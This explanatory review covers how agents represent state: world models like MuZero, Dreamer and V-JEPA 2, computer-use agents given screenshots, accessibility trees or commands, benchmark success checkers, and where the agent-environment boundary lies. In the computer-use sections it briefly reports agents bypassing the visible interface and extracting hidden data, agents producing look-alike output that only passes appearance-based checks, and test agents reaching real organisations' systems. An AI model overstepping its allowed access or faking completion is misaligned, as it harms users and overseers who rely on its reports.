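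In 2025, Blüml and colleagues extended the Pong test to many games, creating more than 200 variations by changing values in the games' memory. Most of the changes make a game easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars that a chicken has to avoid stand still. The researchers had about 130 people practise one of 15 games and then try a variation of it. People improved on 13 of the 15. IMPALA, the pixel agent that handled the changes best, lost more than half its score on 10.

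Changes of colour barely affected agents that used lists of objects, since the lists can leave colour out, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores considerably. An agent given such a list still has to learn which relations between objects matter. The paper's title claims more than these results can support. Each agent learned only one game, from scratch, and the paper defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task.

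### States that the agent learns

People chose all the descriptions discussed so far, though the networks transformed them further. An agent can also learn a latent state, a representation that nobody specified by hand. Many such agents have a world model, which predicts how the latent state will change after each action. The information in the latent state depends on what the model has to predict.

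DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, plays Atari games as well as chess and Go. It works as follows:

1. One network turns recent observations into a vector, the latent state.
2. A second network takes this vector and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next vector.
3. A third network estimates, from any vector, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.
4. A search uses these networks to compare sequences of actions, and the agent takes the action that comes out best.
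5. Training compares the predictions with the rewards the agent received, the returns that followed and the actions that the search favoured, and adjusts all three networks to reduce the errors.

No step in MuZero's training compares the latent vector with the image. Suppose we add a lamp to the corner of the Pong screen, which the agent can switch on and off with the fire button but which has no effect on the ball or the score. Two histories that differ only in the lamp then lead to the same rewards, values and good moves, so MuZero can predict these just as accurately if it gives both histories the same vector. If it does, "the lamp is on" can't be expressed in terms of the vector. The vector may happen to keep some trace of the lamp, because the lamp is in the input, but nothing in training favors keeping it. An impact penalty calculated from the vector could therefore miss changes to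 the lamp.

Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same expected reward plus discounted future value as the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 10 gives the same total, so an agent using that value function would make the same choice, even though the model predicts the wrong next state.

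Dreamer, a family of agents that began in 2020, updates its latent state from the previous state, the last action and the new image. From this state, the model learns to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the game continues. It also learns to predict the next latent state before it receives the next image. The agent then practises on sequences of predicted states. In the Pong example, a state that omitted the lamp would cause errors in reconstructing the lamp's pixels, so training favours keeping the lamp in the state.

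That reason is weaker for objects that cover fewer pixels. A ball two pixels wide and four high covers 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so a model that leaves it out still gets more than 99.9 per cent of the image right. Leaving out a large moving cloud in the background would add far more to the error, although the cloud has no effect on play.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, looked for this problem in DreamerV3 and four other agents with visual world models. They froze each trained world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and then tested that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5 and the new policy scored −20.9. The other four agents scored between 17.7 and 20.8, while the new policies trained in their world models scored between −9.6 and −21. In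 the images the world models generated, balls disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddles.

An agent can play well with such a model if the model only has to be accurate near the situations the agent currently reaches, and training keeps correcting it there. The team tested this explanation by freezing models at different stages while the policies kept learning. Two agents got worse, but the results for the others gave weak, mixed or no support. The team also trained new models with an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels. Four of the five designs improved by 5.8 to 12 points, but the best average score was still −1, and the method requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters. Each of the original five agents came from a single training run, but the same gap appeared in most of 26 Atari games for the four agents the team tested more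 widely.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learns from video without any reward. During training, it hides parts of a video and predicts vectors for them from the visible parts. It measures its error against target vectors that an encoder network produces from the hidden parts, so it never reconstructs their pixels. The system could get a perfect score simply by giving every video the same vector. To prevent this, the target vectors come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly.

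A lamp usually stays as it was a moment ago, so the visible frames help predict it in the hidden ones, and it is useful for the vectors to represent it. The exact pattern of static on a television is unpredictable, so the vectors can leave it out. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026), a survey of such systems, orders them by how closely their states follow the observations. Methods that reconstruct pixels are at one end, V-JEPA 2 is in the middle, and MuZero is near the other end.

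| System | What training compares | Reason to keep the lamp | What the state can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | rewards, returns and the search's choices | none | anything with no effect on reward |
| Dreamer | images, rewards and latent states | errors in its pixels | details that cover few pixels and do not affect reward |
| V-JEPA 2 | vectors for hidden parts of a video | it is predictable | details that the visible parts do not help to predict |

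### Enough for prediction, enough for control

These differences make it hard to say which latent state is best. Kim proposes asking what a state is sufficient for. A state is sufficient for prediction if the agent can forecast later observations from it as well as from the full history. It is sufficient for control if it preserves the distinctions that affect value and the choice of action. MuZero is designed for control, so its state can be good enough for choosing moves even if the screen can't be reconstructed from it.

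A state can also be good enough to predict images but not to predict rewards. Suppose a game has two rooms that look identical and go on looking identical whatever the agent does, and the screen doesn't show the score. Pressing the fire button earns a point if the agent came in by the left door and does nothing if it came in by the right door. An agent that only has to predict images can forget which door it used, and then it can't tell whether the optimal value of pressing the button is 1 or 0.

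Training the agent to predict rewards as well as images removes the problem in this example. In theory, a state that predicts every later observation and reward for every sequence of actions is also sufficient for control. Kim makes a similar point about exact belief states, which support both prediction and optimal choice for any reward defined on the hidden state. Real networks have limited capacity and only approximate such states, and capacity used to represent a detailed background is not available for a small ball.

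Kim also distinguishes between predictions based on passive watching and predictions of what an intervention would do. Someone who only watched Pong could predict the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle, but they could not tell from this that the ball would keep moving if somebody held the paddle still. A model needs data about different actions, or assumptions about causes, to predict the effects of interventions.

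The survey reports no experiments, and its formal claims mostly restate known theory. Its practical conclusion is that a state improves by keeping what its purpose requires, which fits the failure of the networks that received both screen and memory. But someone must know the purpose before training. If a designer trains MuZero on the Pong score and later wants the lamp kept on, the designer may need a new latent state as well as a new reward, because the old state does not record whether the lamp is on.

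### Which comes first, goals or states?

MuZero's state representation depends on its reward, while V-JEPA 2 forms one before anyone gives it a goal. Cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about whether humans and other animals are more like MuZero or V-JEPA 2 in this respect.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, derive states from goals. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, their term for histories. In their account, two distributions belong to the same "telic" state if the agent is indifferent between them. A different goal would produce different telic states.

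They apply the idea to rats that smell an odour and then poke their noses into a left or right well for a sugary drink. The odour indicates the left well, the right well or a free choice. The wells differ in how soon the drink comes or how large it is. For a history h, the authors write the rat's goal as:

g(h) = β₁(large drinks − small drinks) + β₂(short delays − long delays) + β₃(right pokes − left pokes)

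The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ measure how much the rat cares about each difference, and their squares add up to 1. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.71 and β₃ is 0, a history with one large drink and a history with one short delay both score 0.71, so they are in the same telic state. Histories that differ only in which side the rat chose also share a telic state.

The fitted weights for drink size and delay were significantly larger for real rats than for simulated rats that chose at random. The weight for side did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the rats wanted larger and earlier drinks, but weak evidence about how rats represent the task, because the researchers chose the three quantities in the formula and fitted only their weights.

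A goal can always be expressed in terms of its own telic states, since each state contains only experiences that rank equally under the goal. But these states may not contain enough information to choose an action. The formula above doesn't include odours, so two histories with the same counts are in the same telic state even if one has just ended with the odour for "left" and the other with the odour for "right". A rat that remembered only its telic state would not know which well to choose. Amir and colleagues avoid this problem in their account of learning by letting the choice depend on the full history. They also acknowledge that they take the possible observations and actions as given, so their account doesn't explain where these come from.

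Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide the world into states. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values because she still divides up her options this way.

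Aronowitz accepts that the states of some artificial agents merely reflect values. A designer who wants a robot to walk through hedge mazes can fix the reward first, then choose the representation with the highest expected reward minus a penalty for using it. If a flat grid has an expected reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, and a detailed three-dimensional scene has an expected reward of 10.5 and a penalty of 5, the designer would choose the grid, because its score is 8 and the scene's is 5.5. For a robot that trims the hedges, the representation would also need to include their heights. In both cases, the reward and the circumstances fully explain the choice of states.

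She argues that human states have other sources. Psychologists have found, for example, that French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changes direction, matching a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Long-term memory also changes slowly, and rebuilding all one's categories after each change of values would take a lot of effort. States can therefore contain information about values that is missing from a person's current rewards.

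This evidence supports the claim that human states don't simply follow from current rewards, but it gives less support to the claim that those states contain values. A French speaker who treats a turn as a new event presumably doesn't care about turns. Masha's case is more relevant because her categories come from something she once valued, but Aronowitz says she could not find a study testing whether past values survive in this way. Someone could also accept everything about Masha's planning and attribute it to habit rather than values.

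Aronowitz's view differs in practice from the ordinary one when goals and states conflict. She describes Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double panes, although he knows that visible coatings protect birds better. On the ordinary view, he has the right values and should improve his categories, whereas Aronowitz thinks he is ambivalent and could become consistent by changing either his values or his categories. She adds the case of Zaid, who picks up bird-related categories from his brother, which gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she is unsure whether readers will find this intuitive.

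For an engineered agent, the designer's intention usually settles the conflict. If a robot is meant to keep a lamp on, but it uses V-JEPA 2's latent state and that state doesn't distinguish lit lamps from unlit ones, the state is faulty and the designer should change it. Masha has no designer, and she could settle her conflict by dropping the question about meat and dairy or by deciding that it still matters to her.

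## Computer-use agents: screenshot, page structure or commands

A designer can sometimes change an agent's state representation without training a new network. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can now operate ordinary computers, and many accept images as well as text. The same model can be given a picture of the screen, a written list of the items on it, or the output of typed commands. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a POMDP, in which the state is the condition of the whole machine, including its files and open programs, and the agent observes only part of it.

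### One file, three descriptions

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that must delete a video called backup_funny_zebra.mp4 from a phone's Movies folder. One receives screenshots and taps on the screen. It takes seven steps to open the Files app, find the folder, search for the video, delete it and check that it has gone. At each step it must recognise the right item in the image and work out where to tap. The screenshot shows what a person would see, including any thumbnail of the video, but not the files further down the list.

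The second description is the accessibility tree, which the operating system or browser produces for screen readers and other assistive software. According to *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for computer-use agents, each node describes one element of the interface. The node for the video might give its type (list item), name, size and position on the screen. An agent that reads this node doesn't have to recognise the file name in an image or guess where to tap, though it still has to go through the same menus. The thumbnail may appear only as "image", because the tree doesn't include a description of a picture unless a developer wrote one.

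Gu and colleagues' other agent uses text commands and never sees the screen. In three steps, it lists the folder's contents, deletes the file by name, and lists the folder again. The delete command takes effect at once, whereas the Files app first asks for confirmation. Commands can also read information that the screenshots in this task would never show, such as the phone's battery history and background processes. Many programs offer similar access through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests they accept from other programs.

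The list of file names leaves out what the videos look like. If the user asks the agent to delete "the video with the zebra in it" and the file is called VID_0412.mp4, the list doesn't identify it, but a thumbnail might. Neither description is simply a more detailed version of the other. Two phones that differ only in the thumbnail are in the same cell for an agent that lists file names, while an agent that looks at the Files app can't distinguish phones that differ only in their background processes.

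### Screenshots and page structure

Xie and colleagues compared screenshots with accessibility trees on 369 tasks, using programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Each agent had 15 steps and saw its three most recent observations and actions. The full trees were far too long for the models, so the researchers kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the most relevant elements. They also tried drawing numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot, so that the agent could choose a number instead of giving coordinates. These are the percentages of tasks that four models completed:

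| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4V | – | 5.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

People who had not used the software before completed 72 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4o did more than twice as well with the tree as with the screenshot, and having both was no better than having the tree alone. This is probably because the tree supplies coordinates, which the models were bad at estimating from images. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from the tree. The numbered boxes clutter the image of a spreadsheet because it has so many cells, and an agent that can only name a box can't click on an exact point inside it.

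Despite these results, Xie and colleagues expected screenshots to be the better choice in the long run, because some software provides no usable tree and the trees are so long. Most testing has since moved towards screenshots. *OS-Omni* and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) both use screenshots alone in their main tests. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the best agents now complete 79 to 83 per cent of the original tasks. Screenshots contain no more information than they did in 2024, so the low scores then were due more to the models than to information missing from the images.

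The new version has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the old ones. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of them within 500 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed 13 per cent. Both earned about half the available partial credit. The agents did worst when they had to recover or keep track of information that was not on the screen. In one task, an agent files an expense claim using an employee's details from an earlier report, and a new email changes the requirements while the agent is working. No single screenshot contains all of this information, so the agent has to remember what it has read and notice when any of it is out of date.

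A screenshot can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. One booking site in the test has a pop-up that keeps moving, so the agent clicks where the close button was in the screenshot and misses it.

An agent that is given only screenshots can still get information that the screen doesn't normally show, by opening a terminal (a window for typing commands) and reading the output. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, APIs and files, and Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37 per cent. These two agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14 per cent. To keep an agent to the visible interface, a designer has to restrict its actions as well as its observations.

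### The same facts in a different format

An accessibility tree differs from a screenshot in both content and format, so comparing them can't show how much format alone matters. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) varied the format separately. They used eight open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and changed only the description of the situation in the prompt.

One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers described the same position in several ways, including:

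- plain English, which lists disks 2, 1 and 0 on peg A, starting from the bottom, and describes the other two pegs as empty
- a dictionary: "A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []
- a matrix with one row for each peg, in which −1 marks an empty place

All three formats identify the position exactly, so they divide the possible positions into the same cells and can express the same goals, but the models did not use them equally well. Llama 3.3-70B got an average of 67 per cent of the disks onto the goal peg with plain English, 27 per cent with the dictionary and 22 per cent with the matrix. DeepSeek-R1-14B did better with the dictionary than with plain English, 45 per cent against 33, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the matrix, some models treated −1 as a disk. The cells determine which goals a description can express, but a particular model may still fail to use the description,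 as the Atari agents did when they ignored their oxygen counter.

Wong and colleagues also replaced the history of the game with a summary of at most 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model rewrote after every move. A player of the Tower of Hanoi needs to know only the current position of the disks. With summaries, DeepSeek-R1-14B's score on the puzzle rose from 0.46 to 0.70 and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 0.81 to 0.98.

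The results were mixed in Messenger, a game in which the agent must collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. DeepSeek-R1-14B's score rose from 0.53 to 1.00, but the smallest model, LLaVA-Phi3, fell from 0.24 to 0.14. Some summaries left out the distances to the other characters, which a player needs to know.

In the last set of tests, the researchers added either an image or a map that the model drew itself using text characters. Images raised the score in 10 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 6, while the maps raised it in 15 and lowered it in 5. The largest effects came in a task where the agent must find an object in a grid of rooms and pick it up. Qwen2.5VL-7B succeeded in 24 per cent of runs with text alone and 68 per cent when it drew its own map. It succeeded in only 16 per cent when a program supplied a correct map instead.

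Wong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from working out the map step by step, rather than from having it, but they acknowledge that the program's map may have been in a format the model found hard to read. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though giving the model correct maps in the style it normally draws would help. The models were also much weaker than the leading commercial ones, which may be less sensitive to format.

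### Screen or commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between commands and screen control. It tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting conditions and success checks for every agent. Some agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Others used ready-made commands for each application, with instructions not to edit the files directly.

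The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks, and the best command agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2 per cent. The gap is larger when the same model uses both methods. GPT-5.4 completed 24.3 per cent with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9 per cent with the screen and 24.3 per cent with commands.

Most of the gap came from limits in the available commands, which could reliably satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the individual conditions that the success checks tested. After the researchers added or repaired commands, GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3 per cent. That score overstates what a normal command agent could do, because the researchers used the success checks to decide what to repair. Even with these changes, the agent completed only 35 per cent of the web tasks, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-5.4 using the screen.

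Each interface made some tasks much easier. One task was to draw a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command agents created these directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. Another was to add four chapter labels to an audio recording, and only the screen agents succeeded. A set of commands is also a description of an application, and someone has to choose what it includes.

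The screen agents' main problem was carrying out long sequences of operations. Telling GPT-5.4 exactly which menus and buttons to use reduced its average time on 176 tasks from 397 to 315 seconds, but raised its success rate only from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent.

In Gu and colleagues' tests on phones, Claude Opus 4.7, using commands alone, completed 71.8 per cent of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test. The best screen agent they ran completed 69.3 per cent. On MobileWorld, a harder test, the scores were 51.9 and 43.2 per cent. But the screen agents were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained for phones, while the best command agents used leading commercial models. The results therefore show that an agent can do well without seeing the screen, but not that commands are better for the same model.

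Some tasks also can't be done with commands, however capable the model is. Gu and colleagues found command solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The other 13 involve things like copying the text from a photographed receipt or recording audio.

They also wrote 45 kinds of task that suit commands, such as answering "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?", which requires information from both the calendar and the messages. Command agents completed 61 to 69 per cent of these tasks and screen agents 22 to 33 per cent. The researchers chose the tasks to favour commands, so the gap is weak evidence of how the agents would compare in ordinary use. It does show that tests designed around screens leave out some requests people might reasonably make.

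*OpenComputer* (2026) compared screen and command interfaces on 343 desktop tasks suited to both. Screen agents succeeded more often, but the command agent was much faster. Combining the two interfaces may work better than using either alone. *CUA-Universe* (2026) gave its own agent commands as well as the screen, and the agent completed 41 more of 244 tasks from the original OSWorld.

An earlier experiment on copies of websites, *Beyond Browsing* (2024), let an agent browse, call APIs or do both. The agent did both in 78 per cent of tasks and completed 42 per cent of those. It completed 25 per cent of the tasks in which it only browsed. The agent's choice may have depended on the task, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the interface.

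### What counts as success

Whichever interface the agent uses, there has to be a way to check whether it has done the task. In OSWorld, a program inspects the machine after the agent stops. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the program reads the browser's stored cookies. The screen could look the same whether or not the agent had deleted them, so a final screenshot would not be enough to check.

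Suppose the task is to change a figure in a spreadsheet from 400 to 450. One checker looks for 450 in the final screenshot, and another reads the file on the disk. A third makes the spreadsheet program save its open document, then reads the file. OSWorld does this in some tasks to make the results easier to collect. The checkers can disagree:

| What the agent did | Screenshot | File | File after automatic save |
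|---|---|---|---|
| typed 450 and saved | pass | pass | pass |
| typed 450 but did not save | pass | fail | pass |
| changed the file by command, with the old version still open | fail | pass | fail, if the old version overwrites the file |

Each column is a different objective for what looks like the same task. The screenshot check is an observation-based objective. An agent trained on it would have no reason to save its work unless the screen showed that there were unsaved changes. The file check is an environment-based objective, computed from the machine's stored state. An agent trained with the automatic save would also have no reason to save, even though its checker reads the file.

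Similar disagreements occur in real tests. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* asks for a bracket in a mechanical design program. Agents failed it because their models looked reasonable but had the wrong geometry. Another task requires a slide transition called Morph, which animates objects from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 instead produced a series of rendered images, which may look like the transition when played but does not contain it. Zhou and colleagues also describe screen agents that stopped when their work appeared complete, without checking that the program had saved or exported the file.

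A checker that reads files can still give the wrong verdict. *OSWorld 2.0* warns that if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route can pass. The checker treats the two routes as equivalent, although the goal distinguishes them. Other goals concern appearance, such as whether an edited photograph looks as the user wanted, and are hard to write as a test on a file. For these, *OSWorld 2.0* uses a language model as a judge, which accounts for 11.5 per cent of the total score.

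Checkers can also be too strict. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures and concluded that 15.3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. In eight of the 57 runs from OSWorld, the agent had reached a valid solution that the checker did not recognise. The review covered only failures, so it does not estimate how often the checkers pass work they should reject.

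Two of the other OSWorld failures came from broken tasks. One task asked the agent to show the battery percentage, but the virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, had no battery information. Designers can also overlook something the environment does contain, which can be more dangerous. In 2026, agents in several security tests reached the systems of real organisations because the designers had not accounted for the test environment's live connection to the outside world.

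## A robot with a camera and a notebook: where the environment begins

The designers of those security tests were wrong about how far the environment extended, but a designer also has to decide where it begins. Suppose a robot runs on a battery, watches a room through a camera and uses its arm to write in a paper notebook. The battery, camera and notebook could each belong to the agent or to its environment, and textbooks place the boundary differently. *Agents Situated in Environments* describes a robot as a computational engine coupled with physical sensors, and its environment as the physical setting, so the camera is part of the agent. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), usually put the camera in the environment.

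### What the agent can change at will

The relevant chapter of their book, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general rule: anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. The line therefore usually runs inside the robot's body, with the sensors and motors on the far side. For a person, the muscles and skeleton would be part of the environment too. Applied to the robot, the rule gives these answers:

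| Part | What the program can do | What it cannot do | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | point it at the window | choose the image it then receives | environment |
| Battery | save power, drive to the charger | set the charge to 100 per cent | environment |
| Notebook | move the arm so that the pen writes | guarantee that the words appear and stay there | environment |
| Number in working memory | set it to any value | – | agent |

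The line between the agent and its environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. The robot may know exactly how its battery discharges, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The chapter's can-collecting robot always knows whether its battery is high or low, but the battery can still run flat during a search. The robot then has to be rescued and loses 3 points, while each can it collects earns it 1 point.

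The chapter also puts the calculation of reward outside the agent, even if it takes place inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task. One robot can contain several agents, each with its own boundary between agent and environment. For a program that decides where to go, the arm's controller is part of the environment, while the controller receives that program's decisions as part of its state.

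Arbitrary control is a demanding standard. A trained program usually can't set its own learned weights, which the training algorithm adjusts, so the standard, taken literally, could put the weights outside the agent too. Notes in a file on the robot's disk are also hard to classify. The program can normally write anything there, but the disk may fill up or another program may overwrite the file.

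### Moving the line

An exercise in the chapter asks where to draw the line for someone driving a car. The actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, or choices of destination. The robot allows similar choices:

| Line drawn around | Actions | Observations | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| the program and its working memory | motor voltages | images, battery readings | everything else, including the camera, battery and notebook |
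| the robot's body | pushing, lifting, writing | light reaching the lens, contact with objects | the room and the notebook |
| the robot and the notebook | pushing, lifting | light and contact from the room | the room without the notebook |

If the agent includes both the robot and the notebook, writing in the notebook and reading from it are internal events, like a program storing a number and looking it up.

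Suppose the designer tells the robot to leave its environment as it found it. If the boundary between agent and environment runs around the program, the robot breaks this instruction by using its battery, turning its camera or writing a note. If the boundary runs around the body, the robot may use its battery but not write in the notebook. If the boundary also includes the notebook, the robot may fill every page, even if it belongs to someone else. "Keep the notes accurate" is also an environment-based objective only if the notebook is outside the boundary. A designer who cares about the notebook should name it in the goal rather than rely on the word "environment" to cover it.

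Moving the boundary between agent and environment sometimes changes only the description. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers an Atari agent that shrinks each screen before its network receives it. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but the optimal Q-values can differ, and so can the guarantees that theorists derive from them.

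Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one possible action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. Suppose shrinking the images has made them identical. Whether 0.5 is correct depends on whether the shrinking belongs to the agent or the environment, even though the learner and its data are the same either way. If it belongs to the agent, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, so the learner is wrong by 0.5 each time. A standard theorem then guarantees only an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, there is only one image, with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. The same theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5.

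This result assumes that the reward also stays the same. If the designer rewards the robot for leaving "the environment" unchanged, moving the line changes the reward, and the robot may behave differently.

### What the agent can register

Once someone has drawn the line, the agent's own responses divide everything outside it into cells. The earlier examples took the sensing map b, from world states to observations, as given. Biehl, in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), derives such a map from how the agent and the environment affect each other. At each step the agent is in an internal state m and the environment is in a state e, and the next state of each depends on both. Two environment states e₁ and e₂ belong to the same cell if, for every current agent state m and every next agent state m′:

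P(m′ | m, e₁) = P(m′ | m, e₂)

Each cell is one sensor value. Biehl proves that if the agent receives only the sensor value at each step, rather than the full environment state, the probability of every sequence of agent and environment states stays the same. The sensor values therefore contain everything about the environment that influences the agent.

The same construction works in the other direction, so agent states that have the same effect on the environment's next state count as one action. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes a related symmetry in the usual definitions, where swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which side is the agent.

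Biehl gives an example with two agent states and three environment states, holding the agent's current state fixed. To make it concrete, let the robot's next internal state be either "light" or "dark". The environment has a lit lamp, an unlit lamp with a glowing photograph over the lens, or an unlit lamp with a clear lens. The probabilities of "light" in these three situations are q, r and s:

| Case | q (lit lamp) | r (photograph) | s (unlit lamp) | Cells |
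|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = r = s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | one, containing all three |
| q = r, but s differs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | lit lamp and photograph together, unlit lamp alone |
| all differ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | three |

When all three probabilities are equal, the environment has no influence on the robot's next state, and Biehl counts this as no perception. When all three differ, the robot still can't identify the situation with certainty, since it may record "light" in any of them. The cells describe how the situations affect the robot, and an observer needs the probabilities to work out the cells. The cells can also depend on the robot's current state. If its camera is off, for example, all three situations may have the same effect. The general definition puts two situations in different cells if they affect the robot differently in at least one of its states.

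Looking further ahead can split cells but never merge them. Suppose we compare situations by the probabilities of the robot's next two states instead of only the next one. Adding these up over the second state gives the probabilities for the first, so two situations with different one-step probabilities must also have different two-step probabilities.

In the case where the lit lamp and the photograph share a cell, the two situations go into separate cells if the photograph falls off after the first step. If each record depends only on the situation at that moment, the probability of recording "light" twice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the lit lamp, but 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with the photograph.

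A closed notebook works the same way. Its contents don't affect the robot's next internal state, but they may affect a later one, after the robot opens the notebook. If the notebook counts as part of the agent, its contents are part of the agent's state, and a visitor who scribbles on a page changes the agent directly.

Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* traces the idea that an agent's abilities shape its environment to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early work on problem solving. On that view, two agents with different senses and actions have different task environments, even if their goals and physical surroundings are the same.

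### Memory outside the agent

People often store information in their surroundings. A cook who can see the broken eggs doesn't have to remember breaking them. Agre and Horswill also give the example of hospitals, where staff can't see germs. They treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin, so they can tell which it is from its location. Similarly, the robot's notebook can keep a record that the lamp was off at noon, even after the program has deleted the image.

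Martin, Mince and colleagues, in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), tried to measure how much internal memory such records can replace. They define a bounded agent by a finite set S of internal states, a policy π for choosing actions, and a function τ that converts the available signals into the observations the agent receives. In their example, a camera produces larger images than a robot can handle, and τ reduces them. They treat both the camera and τ as parts of the environment that the designer chooses, although τ is also part of their definition of the agent. As Jiang's example shows, this kind of processing can be counted as part of either the agent or the environment.

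Martin and colleagues call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some different observation earlier. If Alice folds the corner of a page whenever she stops reading, she can tell from a folded page that she previously saw it unfolded. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about what the agent will observe next. The proof assumes that the agent can also tell from the artifact when the earlier observation happened, which is often not possible with a folded page. The definition is also strict. If a visitor could have written "lamp off at noon", the note isn't an artifact, because it doesn't guarantee that the robot saw anything. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that records can be useful without being certain, and leave uncertain ones to future work.

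In their experiments, agents searched for a hidden goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, seeing only the nine squares around them. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and returned the agent to the start. Some agents saw a path drawn on the floor and others saw only faint random patterns. The simplest agents calculated each action's value as a weighted sum of pixels. These are their average total rewards over 30 runs:

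| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Random path | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights and no path. But an agent with 16 weights also sees only 16 pixels, so the two agents differ in field of view as well as memory. The path made less difference to neural networks, which saw the full image whatever their size. The largest network scored 4,474 with the shortest path and 4,179 without it.

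Even a random path helped most of the simple agents, so they were not just following a route to the goal. But the researchers drew these paths in advance, so the paths were more like signposts than memories. A trail that the agent leaves as it moves is closer to the robot's notebook. In the test of such trails, an agent with 256 weights and a trail scored 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 of an agent with 400 weights and no trail. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the trail replaced internal memory. However, the agent with 256 weights also outscored the one with 400 when neither had a trail, so the extra weights were not helping. The results are good evidence that helpful markings reduce the capacity an agent needs, but only weak evidence that an agent's own trail does so.

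### Is a thermostat an agent?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has standard models of environments but no standard model of an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system has agency at all depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices that the paper calls arbitrary. The paper uses a thermostat as one of its main examples and adopts a common definition of agency, in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

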